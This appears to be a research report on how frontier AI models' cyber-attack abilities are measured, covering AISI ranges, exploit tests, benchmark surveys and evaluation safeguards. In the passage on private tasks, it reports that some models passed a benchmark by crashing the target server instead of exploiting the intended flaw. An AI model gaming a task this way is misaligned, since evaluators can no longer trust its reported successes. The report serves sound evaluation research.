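Claims that two models are equally good have the same weakness. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos each succeeded in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts each, the 95% interval for the difference between their success rates runs from about −36 to 36 percentage points.

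Ten attempts can be enough to tell two models apart when the gap between their results is wide. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. The most capable models had completed it six and seven times. If the models were equally capable, the probabilities of gaps at least this large would be 0.06 and 0.02.

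The same assessment shows a much clearer gap on 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved full control of the program, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 flaws. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap, but the test is weak evidence about software other than V8.

Kimi K3's single completion, if genuine, proves that it can carry out this attack under these conditions. The Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 2% to 40%, but one genuine completion is enough to rule out a rate of zero. Someone needs to check the transcript, because a grading error or an unintended shortcut could produce a success that isn't evidence of this ability.

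*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI paper, uses a stricter rule. It counts a benchmark task as one a model can solve only if the model succeeds in at least two of five runs, to rule out lucky successes. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 41% chance of at least one success in five runs but only an 8% chance of at least two. This rule makes sense for measuring what a model can do dependably, but it would usually miss a rare ability that a safety team wants to know about.

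### What partial credit adds and hides

Counting completed steps gives more information than counting completed attacks. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Opus 4.6 never completed the attack, so it would have scored zero without partial credit.

The average can also hide how much completed runs raise it. Mythos Preview's three completed runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. Its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, so without the completed runs its lead over Opus 4.6 shrinks from six steps to two. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, but about 15 without its one completed run.

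An average over 32 steps is less reliable than an average over 32 tasks. The steps build on one another, so a single obstacle at step 18 can keep a model from reaching any of the 14 that follow. The steps also vary in difficulty, so a model that gets past one hard step may then complete several easy ones.

Partial results also help explain failures. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, but AISI's records showed that Mythos Preview's failed April attempts had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. The test therefore provided little evidence of how well the model could attack industrial systems.

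AISI's charts shade a band from the lowest to the highest result across runs. This band is not a confidence interval, and it tends to widen with more runs. For normally distributed results, its expected width is 2.3 standard deviations with five runs and 3.5 with 15. AISI ran three of the older models 15 times up to 10 million tokens but five times up to 100 million, and marked the change with a dashed line. These models' bands would probably narrow at that line even if the models became no more consistent.

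With so few runs, one step can change a finding. McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer Mythos checkpoint levelled off on The Last Ones before reaching the token limit. They define levelling off as an average score rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. They made five runs per model, so one extra step in one run during the second half of the budget would have raised that rate to about two points. The finding therefore means that no run advanced a step in that half, and any runs that had already finished couldn't have.

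### A time horizon that depends on six tasks

AISI also tracks progress with a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete with a given chance of success. Length is the time a human expert would need. The tasks come from a separate collection of smaller challenges, such as analysing a compiled program or attacking a website. AISI timed experts on more than a third of them and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

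AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* credits the method to METR, a research non-profit that uses it for software tasks. The evaluator runs a model on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its success rates. The curve assumes that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time task length doubles. If the odds halve with each doubling and a model solves half of all four-hour tasks, its odds of success are 1 to 1 on those tasks, 2 to 1 on two-hour tasks and 4 to 1, or 80%, on one-hour tasks. The model then has a 50% time horizon of four hours and an 80% time horizon of one hour.

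AISI estimated an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The method starts to fail for the newest models, because an evaluator can locate the horizon only if the model's success rate drops within the range of task lengths tested. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and also the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

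Results like these are consistent with both a model whose success rate drops sharply at 15 hours and one that could still handle 100-hour tasks, so AISI's error bars for the two models extend very far upwards. The lower end is also uncertain, because a model that can solve only 80% of all tasks of this length has a 26% chance of solving every task in a sample of six. Repeating the runs doesn't increase the number of tasks. AISI says that without the token limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a time horizon.

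AISI reports the trend as a *doubling time*, the number of months the horizon takes to double. If the doubling time is D months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) per year. AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, so its estimate of yearly growth rose from a factor of 2.8 to 5.9.

The revision doesn't prove that progress sped up between November and February. The later estimate starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, while the *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers growth since early 2023 and gives eight months as an upper bound. If progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, leaving out the slower early period would shorten the estimated doubling time even if the pace hadn't changed since. The *Trends Report* also relied on experts' estimates of task length, whereas the later work includes measurements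 of how long experts took. The required success rate doesn't explain the change, because AISI's November estimate was eight months at both 50% and 80%.

AISI checked whether the February estimate depended on a single model by leaving out one model at a time and recalculating. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This *leave-one-out analysis* suggests that no single model drives the estimate, but it doesn't test the choice of tasks, since every model attempted the same six long ones. If those six suit AI models unusually well, leaving out a model won't reveal it. METR's separate software tasks provide better support for the estimate, because AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for them over a similar period.

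### Two bugs behind most of the Firefox exploits

The system card for Mythos Preview includes a test that shows how a large number of runs can mislead. Claude Opus 4.6 had found crashes in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, and Mozilla fixed the flaws in the next version. Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 categories and asked models to turn them into working attacks on Firefox 147. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which would normally contain such an attack.

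A model got full credit if it could run arbitrary code, and half credit for partial control of the crash. Anthropic ran the test five times for each category, 250 times in all. Each run's instructions named one category as a starting point, but the model could look through all the crashes and choose which to exploit.

Almost every successful run by Mythos Preview used the same two bugs, whatever the starting point, so Anthropic repeated the test without the crashes from those bugs. The system card shows the results only as charts, which the web page *Firefox 147* transcribes as follows.

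| Model | Full control, all bugs | Full control, two bugs removed | Full or partial, all bugs | Full or partial, two bugs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 4.4% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | about 0% | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 0.8% | 4.4% | 12.0% |

Between the two tests, Mythos Preview's rate of full control fell by a factor of 16, while its combined rate of full and partial control hardly changed. With half credit for partial control, its average score would fall from 78% to 45%. The size of the decline therefore depends on how much credit partial control gets.

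The original 72.4% corresponds to 181 successes in 250 runs, which gives a Wilson interval of 67% to 78%. That interval is a fair estimate of the success rate if Anthropic repeated the test with the same bugs. It is far too narrow for a claim about other browser bugs, because the 250 runs mostly measured one model's success with two bugs.

An ordinary leave-one-out analysis would have missed this. If S is the average score on N tasks and sᵢ the score on task i, the average without that task is

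(N × S − sᵢ)/(N − 1).

With 50 crash categories and a score of 72.4%, leaving out any one category gives a score between 71.8% and 73.9%, which looks very stable. Removing one of the two bugs might not have changed the score much either, since the model could have used the other. An evaluator has to read the transcripts to find what the successful runs have in common, then remove all of it at once.

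Anthropic reran the test without the two bugs instead of just deleting the successes that used them. This matters because a run that succeeded with an easy bug doesn't show whether the model could have used a harder one. Sonnet 4.6 did better in the rerun, which deleting old results could not have revealed. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had recognised the two bugs as promising but couldn't exploit them, and that it explored the others more thoroughly once those two were gone.

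Mythos Preview remained the best of the three models in the second test, and Anthropic says the model could achieve full control with four different bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6. There is good evidence that it was better at this kind of work. But Anthropic used the Firefox work as its example when it told the public that the model was "in a different league" at developing exploits. Readers who know only the 72.4% figure would greatly overestimate how often the model could take over a browser engine through an arbitrary bug.

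### Every completed run on a harder network

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* presented results from a harder range, the network of a fictional research company. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a way in. The model has to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password for the research section.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Wilson intervals for the two successful models have lower bounds of 76% and 74%, so these results, unlike those on The Last Ones, support a claim about how often the models succeed on this network.

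The 23 successes are not enough to estimate how often the models would succeed on other networks, because they all came from the same one. That network also had a wrongly configured router, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fault let the models make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers. GPT-5.6 Sol failed anyway, presumably with the same advantage, so the fault didn't make the task easy. But measuring how much it helped the two Astra models would require new runs on a corrected network. AISI plans to correct the fault in future versions.

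AISI describes the results as ["a floor, not a ceiling"], and it has good reasons to expect more from the models with larger budgets, better software around them or a human guiding them. But the attack was also made easier because no security team was watching and AISI had turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. The results are therefore a minimum only for this network under these conditions, and the models could do worse against a defended company.

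The test also went from too hard to too easy in one generation of models. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. A score can jump from 0% to 100% without a similar jump in skill. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and one mistake ends it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 4% of its runs, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 74%. Real models can often recover from mistakes, but long chains of steps still exaggerate differences in skill.

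Both Astra models always succeeded, so they differed only in speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" in Engadget's headline was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also gives that time, without mentioning that a typical run took about three times as long.

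### When one success is enough

Evaluators could reply that these statistical objections miss the purpose of the tests. A government that wants to know whether AI can break into a company network doesn't need to know whether it succeeds 30% or 60% of the time. One genuine success shows that a model can do it, and an attacker may be able to try again. For three successes in ten attempts, the lower end of the Wilson interval is 11%. Even at that rate, an attacker with ten independent tries would have a 68% chance of succeeding at least once.

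A few successes are a good reason to act when the precautions are worth taking anyway. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took this approach after the Zero Energy test. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, as saying that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he urged organisations to repair vulnerabilities within hours and to disconnect old systems they can't protect. Those measures would make sense whether the models could break into 5% or 50% of British company networks.

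However, even a claim about what is possible applies only to the conditions of the test. AISI concluded from The Last Ones that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The three completions prove this only for one simulated network. Extending the claim to similar networks is reasonable, because weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords are common, but it requires judging how similar the networks are. An attacker might not get ten tries on a network with active defenders.

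Comparisons and forecasts also need success rates. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. It based this on GLM-5.2, released in June, which performed about as well as Opus 4.6 from February on the smaller cyber tasks and about as well as Opus 4.5 from the previous November on the ranges. The four-month figure therefore comes from the smaller tasks and the seven-month figure from the ranges, and neither allows for chance. The NCSC now uses a similar lag, four to six months, to predict that open models will probably match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027, but evidence that a model can complete a task isn't enough to support a date like that.

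A few failures also don't show that a model can't do something, although a success does show that it can. Anthropic's system card said that Mythos Preview's failure to complete an industrial range within the token limit bounded how much the model had improved. About a month later, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed Cooling Tower three times.

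## Surveys of what published studies report

To see how common these weaknesses are, several groups have gone through larger sets of papers with a checklist. They counted how many papers give the number of runs or use a statistical test, and how many may have tested a model on its own training data. Individual cases can't show how common a weakness is, because researchers look most closely at results that surprise them. The oldest surveys predate today's language models.

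### Fuzzing papers before and after 2018

Two runs of a fuzzer with the same settings can give very different results, as can two runs of a language model. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) examined 32 papers that proposed better fuzzers, found by starting from ten influential papers and following citations. Seventeen of the 32 didn't mention the number of runs, which Klees and colleagues took to mean one. Only three gave confidence intervals, and none tested whether chance could explain the difference between two fuzzers.

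Klees and colleagues compared a popular fuzzer, AFL, with an improved version, AFLFast. On one program, a single AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and a single AFLFast run found about 800. The medians of 30 runs were roughly 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast, so anyone who saw only those two single runs would have picked the weaker fuzzer.

Results also depended on which programs were tested. AFLFast generally did better on a collection of programming tools, but it had no statistically significant advantage on two image and video programs. The 32 papers used a median of seven real programs, mostly hand-picked, with little overlap between papers.

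The recommendations that followed included repeated runs and a statistical test. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) found that researchers had only partly adopted them, and none of the studies it lists used 30 runs. For *SoK* (2024), Schloegel, Bars and colleagues randomly selected 150 of 289 fuzzing papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2023.

| Missing from the paper | Klees and colleagues, 32 papers | Schloegel and colleagues, 150 papers |
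|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 17 (53%) | 21 (14%) |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 29 (91%) | 109 (73%) |
| Statistical test | 32 (100%) | 94 (63%) |

Reporting seems to have improved, although some of the difference may come from how the two groups chose their papers. The random sample includes more than half of the 289 papers. Allowing for sampling error, the share of all 289 without a statistical test is probably between 57% and 68%.

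Some of the statistical tests that researchers did use could not have found a significant difference. The usual one, the Mann–Whitney test, ranks the runs of both fuzzers together and calculates how often chance would produce a ranking at least that uneven. With three runs each, there are 20 ways to divide the six ranks, and in two of them one fuzzer wins every comparison, so the two-sided probability can never fall below 2/20, or 10%, however large the difference. With four or five runs, the test can detect a difference only if nearly every run of one fuzzer beats nearly every run of the other. Schloegel and colleagues found 22 papers that used this test with five runs or fewer.

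### Thirty papers on machine learning for security

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues checked 30 papers on subjects such as malware detection for ten pitfalls. The two most common correspond to problems with task selection and contamination. *Sampling bias*, data that doesn't represent the real security problem, affected at least part of the work in 90% of the papers. *Data snooping*, training with information that would not be available in practice, such as the test data, affected 73%. The papers discussed only 22% of the pitfalls the reviewers found.

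Arp and colleagues chose the papers as representative examples from four top conferences, not at random, so the 90% is not an estimate for the whole field. They also asked the researchers who wrote the papers for their opinion of the findings. The 49 who replied had written 13 of the 30 papers and agreed with 63% of the findings on average.

An experiment with a detector of malicious Android apps shows how sampling bias can raise a score. When the harmless apps came from Google Play and the malicious ones from Chinese app stores, the detector caught 96% of the malicious apps. One of its five most useful clues was the address play.google.com, so it had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from. When both kinds came from Google Play, it caught 85% of the malicious apps.

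Arp and colleagues also warn against removing test examples with uncertain labels, because doing so is a form of sampling bias and data snooping. By that standard, AWS introduced a bias when it moved disputed code samples out of the scored part of its Deception Benchmark.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) claims that Arp and colleagues quantified how much of the reported performance is due to these pitfalls. But they measured such effects in case studies from four fields, and those don't show how inaccurate the scores in the 30 papers were.

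### Seventy-two papers on language models

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to language models. They reviewed 72 papers from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 30 of the papers are on finding or repairing vulnerabilities, and most of the rest are on the security of the models themselves. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls.

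All 72 papers had at least one flaw, but the threshold was low. Not fully identifying the exact version of a model was enough to count, and 62 papers had that flaw. This omission can still affect results. When Evertz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on detecting hateful posts with three versions of GPT-4, the share detected ranged from 41% to 82%.

The survey counts 47 papers, or 65% (another passage gives 57%), with actual or likely *data leakage*, which includes training-data contamination. The reviewers found leakage in at least part of the work in 20 of these papers. They rated the other 27 as "likely" without direct evidence, for example because the test data had been online before the model's training ended. Only ten of the 47 papers discussed the problem.

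Evertz and colleagues ran two experiments on leakage. In the first, they trained a small model to recognise vulnerable code in three public datasets and then added some of the test examples to its training data. Adding a fifth of the test set raised the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of vulnerabilities found, by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain was almost proportional to the amount added. This shows that leakage can inflate a score, but the model was trained on the labelled test examples for ten rounds. A large model whose training data included a solution only once, among billions of web pages, may retain much less of it.

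The second experiment used one of those datasets, PrimeVul, which contains vulnerabilities from well-known open-source projects. The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to complete 100 functions and 100 programmers' notes from the first half of each. No model completed any of them, even approximately. For each model and kind of text, the Wilson interval for 0 out of 100 has an upper limit of 3.7%. Evertz and colleagues consider this strong evidence that leakage is unlikely here. But a model that can't reproduce a function may still have memorized that it was vulnerable, or what the repair changed.

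This result also weakens the count of 47 papers as evidence of contamination. A paper that used public data like PrimeVul would be rated "likely", yet the researchers found no trace of PrimeVul in the models. The 27 "likely" cases show that exposure was possible, but not how much any score rose.

### How many runs penetration-testing studies use

None of the nine pitfalls concerns the number of runs. The best count comes from *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025), which reviewed 19 papers from 2023 to early 2025. The papers cover 18 systems that use language models to attack computers.

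| Runs per model | Systems |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 |
| No number in the survey | 4 |

Happe and Cito give the range as one to six runs in their text, but that must be a mistake, because their table includes the study with ten runs and their average of 4.6 is correct only if that study is included.

The study with ten runs had a single machine as its target, and the one with six had a single simulated network. Across all the test environments, the median number of tasks was 15. For the invented model with an expected score of 62.5%, the score on a test of 15 similar tasks has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points with one run per task and 9.9 with five. Even with five runs, the score remains very uncertain because there are so few tasks.

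The survey also describes a problem with task selection. Happe and Cito report that Happe's team first used a practice machine with several vulnerabilities but later built a separate machine for each type, because the models would otherwise always have taken the same easy routes. Three other benchmarks describe their tasks only in broad categories, so readers can't check whether a few easy routes account for most of the successes.

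Erdem cites this survey to justify his 100 runs per model. He overstates when he writes that earlier studies, including two by Fang and colleagues, did not repeat trials under identical conditions, since the survey lists five runs for each of those two. He also says he chose 100 for practical reasons such as cost, without first calculating how large a difference 100 runs could detect.

Most of the 2026 studies discussed in this report use few runs per condition. Le and colleagues used one, Al-Kaswan and colleagues three, and Tal and colleagues five. Public targets also remain common. Part of Erdem's target was OWASP Juice Shop, a security training website whose solutions are easy to find online, so the models may have seen them in training.

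*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) also used public material. It extended open-source collections of vulnerable software and based its 12 scenarios on published reports of real attacks, though it added a previously undisclosed flaw. In complete attacks, the tool PentestGPT succeeded 39% of the time when a person carried out its commands and 31% when software did. The published totals are consistent with three runs per scenario, or 36 runs for each version. Even if those runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the eight-point difference would be about −14 to 30 points.

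### Whether many tasks make up for single runs

*CyberDualEval* argues that having many tasks compensates for running each one only once. This is true for an average score. Suppose a tester has 200 runs of the same invented model to divide among tasks. When the average is used to estimate performance on similar tasks, its standard deviation is 6.1 points with five runs on each of 40 tasks, but 3.4 points with one run on each of 200. The tester can also calculate an error bar from single runs, so having many tasks doesn't justify omitting it.

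The argument holds only if the tasks are largely independent. Yang and colleagues' 346 tasks come from 12 scenarios, or about 29 tasks per scenario. If results from the same scenario had a correlation of only 0.1, the tasks would give as much information as about 92 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure would be 37.

Adding tasks also makes a score more reliable only to the extent that chance effects in different runs are independent. When Anthropic's servers were overloaded during Erdem's test, the errors interrupted 39 of Claude's 100 runs. They would have disrupted a 1,000-task benchmark that night in the same way. If session conditions shift all the results together by an amount with standard deviation s, they add s² to the variance of the score, however many tasks there are. For the invented model, 1,000 independent tasks give a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A shared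 shift with a standard deviation of 3 points would raise that to 3.4, and only more sessions at other times would reduce the shift's contribution.

A single run also can't show how reliably a model solves each task. Even a large benchmark may contain only a few tasks hard enough to separate two strong models.

### Missing details and wrong results

A paper that leaves out its error bars may still be right. The original AFLFast study ran each experiment eight times and did not report variance. With 30 runs, Klees and colleagues largely confirmed its results under the original conditions, in which the fuzzer started from an empty file. When they started it from a valid file, AFLFast lost its advantage on one of the programs. The original study's narrow choice of conditions had made the advantage look more general than it was.

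Repeating an experiment is a better check than reading the paper, but it takes far more work. Schloegel and colleagues tried to reproduce parts of eight fuzzing papers and could not fully support the papers' claims. One fuzzer produced the claimed crashes in a program only after they lowered a memory limit, which the original team had also done but had not mentioned in the paper. A reviewer with a checklist would not have noticed the omission. The eight papers can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the field, because Schloegel and colleagues chose papers that had caught their attention.

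A survey can also miss information that a paper contains. Happe and Cito list no number of runs for Cybench, although the Cybench paper by Zhang and colleagues reports results for one run per task and for the best of three runs.

A paper can admit a weakness without measuring its effect. Erdem discloses the server errors but calls the resulting confidence intervals only "slightly optimistic". Claude succeeded in all 61 runs that the errors did not cut short, so the errors may have lowered its reported success rate of 61% by more than 30 points. A survey that recorded only whether he discussed the problem would count his paper as a good example.

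All five surveys cover research papers, and the most recent stopped collecting them in May 2025. None includes the system cards and institute reports that inform decisions about releasing new models, so the surveys' counts don't measure how common the same omissions are in those documents.

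## Safeguards and what each one costs

Many of the safeguards against these distortions require little more than extra record-keeping, but others reduce one distortion and make another worse. New tasks, for example, keep a model from remembering the answers, but they also make this year's scores hard to compare with last year's.

### Choosing tasks by a fixed rule

An inclusion rule protects a score only if the benchmark's makers settle on it before they run any model. CVE-Bench's rule is fairly objective. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes the benchmark's tasks as critical-rated flaws in free, open-source, platform-independent web applications. Anyone can apply the rule to the public catalogue and count the flaws that qualify.

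Zhu and colleagues also left out flaws they could not reproduce, and outsiders can't reconstruct that step. Benchmark makers should publish the number of tasks that remain after each stage. Cutting 45 qualifying flaws to 40 can't have changed the score much, but cutting 400 to 40 could have changed it a lot. Recording these counts during selection takes almost no extra work.

If more tasks qualify for a benchmark than its makers can build, they can randomly choose which ones to build. If they want to make claims about software outside the benchmark, they should first choose repositories at random and then a few tasks from each, because a model that solves one task from a repository is more likely to solve the others.

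Sorting candidate tasks into groups and drawing a set number from each (*stratified sampling*) can make the score more precise. Suppose the makers of the hypothetical 40-task benchmark could sort all possible tasks into easy, medium and hard, then draw exactly 20, 10 and 10. This would remove the luck in choosing tasks. With one run per task, the score's standard deviation as an estimate of performance on similar tasks would fall from 7.7 to 5.2 points. Real sorting is never that good, but sorting by human solving time or code size would capture some of the differences in difficulty.

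The category method that Asgari and colleagues tested is similar. In a second example, it estimated DeepSeek V3.2's score to within 0.8 points using 60 of 296 software repair tasks, and cut the cost from $114 to $20. However, it picks the longest tasks in each category first, which could bias the estimate because long tasks may be harder. Drawing tasks at random from each category, in proportion to the category's size, avoids that bias.

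Random sampling is inconvenient because some of the chosen projects won't build. If the benchmark makers replace those with projects that build easily, they bring back the bias that random sampling was meant to remove.

### A working solution for every task

Le and colleagues admitted a bug to their set of 112 only if the original developers' fix passed the same checks as a model's patch. The program had to build, the trigger had to stop causing a crash, and both the old tests and the developers' new one had to pass. If any check failed, they repaired the case or discarded it. The UK's AI Security Institute lists such solvability checks among the practices that its open-source package Inspect Cyber promotes.

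The checks also have to allow for flaws that appear only some of the time. Le and colleagues ran each trigger ten times and required that no run crash. If an unrepaired program crashes in one run out of five, a single run will miss the flaw 80% of the time, but ten runs will miss it only 11% of the time.

The reference solution has to run in the harness that the model will use. A solution that works on a laptop with an internet connection may fail in a test environment without one.

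This safeguard narrows the benchmark. Le and colleagues included only projects that they could build and test in under half an hour and whose developers had added a test with the fix. They acknowledge that their set probably overrepresents well-maintained projects.

Even a grader that accepts the reference solution can fail a model's correct patch. In experiments by Le and colleagues, some agents added their own tests to a file that the grader later tried to change. The grader then stopped with an error and recorded a failure, whether or not the patch was correct. In one complete pass, these errors affected up to about 32% of cases. The researchers now restore the affected files before grading, and they recommend that evaluators record such errors separately from failed patches.

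If evaluators find faulty tasks after the test, they can report the score with and without them, or the two bounds described earlier for tasks that nobody ran. This adds one line to the report. Because readers see both numbers, evaluators are also much less tempted to choose exclusions by their effect on the score.

### Entering live competitions

During a live competition, the solutions are not yet public, so a model cannot remember them or look them up. But entering several AI agents is difficult because each account on the competition's website counts as a team, and one account per agent would fill the scoreboard with artificial teams. If the agents shared an account, the website would mark a challenge as solved as soon as one agent solved it, and the others could no longer attempt it from scratch.

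Lee and colleagues built CTFusion to avoid both problems. All agents share one account, but they submit their flags to a *proxy*, a program between the agents and the website. The proxy keeps a separate list of solved challenges for each agent. When the first agent finds a flag, the proxy forwards it to the website and records it as correct. If a second agent later submits a flag for the same challenge, the proxy checks it against the recorded one without contacting the website. Until then, the second agent sees the challenge as unsolved.

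The agents still have some effect on the competition. The shared account gets credit for every challenge that any of the agents solves, so it may rank higher than the best single agent would have. The proxy also can't recognise a correct flag until the website has accepted one, so it presumably has to pass on wrong guesses before that.

The main drawback is that evaluators can't repeat the test. The events ended before Lee and colleagues could run each agent often enough to calculate reliable confidence intervals. Each event had only 16 to 55 challenges. CTFusion also limits the choice of events because it works with the CTFd platform, which hosted 45 of the 192 online competitions the researchers counted.

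Live events also differ in difficulty, so a fall in score from 10% in March to 6% in June may only mean that the June event was harder. Evaluators can account for this by entering an older model alongside the new one in each event and reporting the gap between them. This works only while the older model is available. Lee and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of one of their follow-up experiments because Anthropic had retired the version they had used.

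They recommend relying mainly on live tests and treating fixed benchmarks as secondary. But their three models finished in the same order on the old challenges as on the live ones. With only three models, that would happen by chance one time in six, so it is weak evidence that the old benchmark still ranks models correctly.

### New tasks and a stable core

A less demanding alternative is to collect tasks whose solutions appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff or, better, after its release, as Peng and colleagues did with their 22 thefts. Evaluators can repeat these tests as often as they like if they block access to the published solutions, but someone has to keep building new tests.

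Automation makes new tasks easier to build. Shi and colleagues use AI agents to turn public vulnerability data into working tasks for CyberGym-E2E. One version of their paper describes 615 vulnerabilities in 120 projects, and another describes 920 vulnerabilities. Adding tasks helps against contamination and small samples, but a CyberGym-E2E score is now hard to interpret without a version number.

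*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) compares a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people's purchases change. It suggests keeping a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and adding a live set drawn from recent vulnerabilities and competitions. If a model improves on the stable set but not on the live one, contamination is a possible reason, though the new tasks may also be harder.

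Abdelnabi and colleagues hypothesise that a model trained on many CTF challenges may have learned how such challenges usually work, which would help it even on new ones. They also point out that new tasks written by AI agents may favour models that resemble those agents, and they recommend using a variety of models to write the tasks.

### Private tasks and hidden answers

Evaluators can also keep their tasks secret. Irregular writes most of its challenges in-house because models tend to memorise solutions to public ones. CAISI labels one of its benchmarks "CVE-Bench (Internal)".

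Keeping tasks private does little to prevent some other problems. Hamin and Edelman report that in at least 4.8% of runs on CAISI's internal benchmark, a model succeeded by overloading the server until it crashed instead of using the intended vulnerability. CAISI found this in its own transcripts, but outsiders could not have found it because they had neither the tasks nor the transcripts. And if a private task uses a published CVE, a model may still have read about the flaw.

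Public answers let others find mistakes. OpenZeppelin could dispute four of the flaws listed in EVMbench only because it could read the code and the answers. Irregular says in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that it will publish the full details of one example challenge from its own suite. Readers would see what the tasks look like, but they couldn't tell from one task chosen by the company how many of the others have errors. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, which describes CAISI's methods, suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and holding back the rest.

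A neutral organisation could also hold the tasks. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, NIST began a programme in July 2026 in which data owners submit unpublished datasets and NIST tests models on them. Its first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet cover cyber tasks. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI is working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate models while keeping data confidential. Such methods matter because many leading models run only on their developers' servers, so evaluators have to send private tasks there and trust the developers not to use them.

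AWS publishes the code samples for its Deception Benchmark but not the labels, so users send in their predictions and AWS calculates the score. About a third of the samples are unscored decoys, so anyone who tries to raise a score by studying samples individually will waste about a third of the effort.

If users could submit without limit and see exact scores, they could change one answer at a time. A score change of about 0.01 percentage points would reveal that the sample is scored and what its label is. A scoring service can prevent this by limiting submissions or rounding scores. Many samples also come in two versions that differ by a small fix, and comparing the two makes it much easier to work out which one is safe.

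Because AWS withholds the labels, users also can't check them and have to trust AWS to be accurate and fair. Amazon's own model, Nova 2 Lite, was one of the 12 in the published results and came seventh in the direct test, so there is no sign of favouritism.

### Targets with no planted flaw

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that has no answers to leak. The model attacks a real system, such as a phone, a database or a file-processing service, with its normal defences and no planted flaw. Irregular fixes the model's starting position, tools and goal, such as reading the contacts on a phone, and hides a flag that the model can see only if it reaches the goal. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* reported the release of version 1.0 in June 2026.

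When a challenge has no known flaw, Irregular can't know how difficult it is, so it predicts the difficulty before any model runs. The prediction uses features such as the programming language, how much scrutiny the code has already had, the defences and the likely number of steps. Irregular sorts the challenges into four bands (Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite) and later compares the predictions with what models achieved. This comparison could become circular, because if a model solves an Elite challenge and the evaluators then decide that it was only Medium, the model gets less credit for solving it.

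This design gives up the safeguard of a working solution for every task, so if all models fail, the attack may be too hard for them or may not exist. Irregular partly addresses this by recording partial progress. On a phone, for example, it installs an app with a unique name that a web browser should not be able to see. If a model with access only to the browser mentions that name in its reasoning, it has probably got past one of the phone's protections, even if it never reaches the contacts.

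Successes also leave the benchmark with fewer usable challenges. When a model finds a new flaw, Irregular reports it to the company responsible, which will normally repair it. Once the flaw is public, the challenge no longer tests whether a model can discover it.

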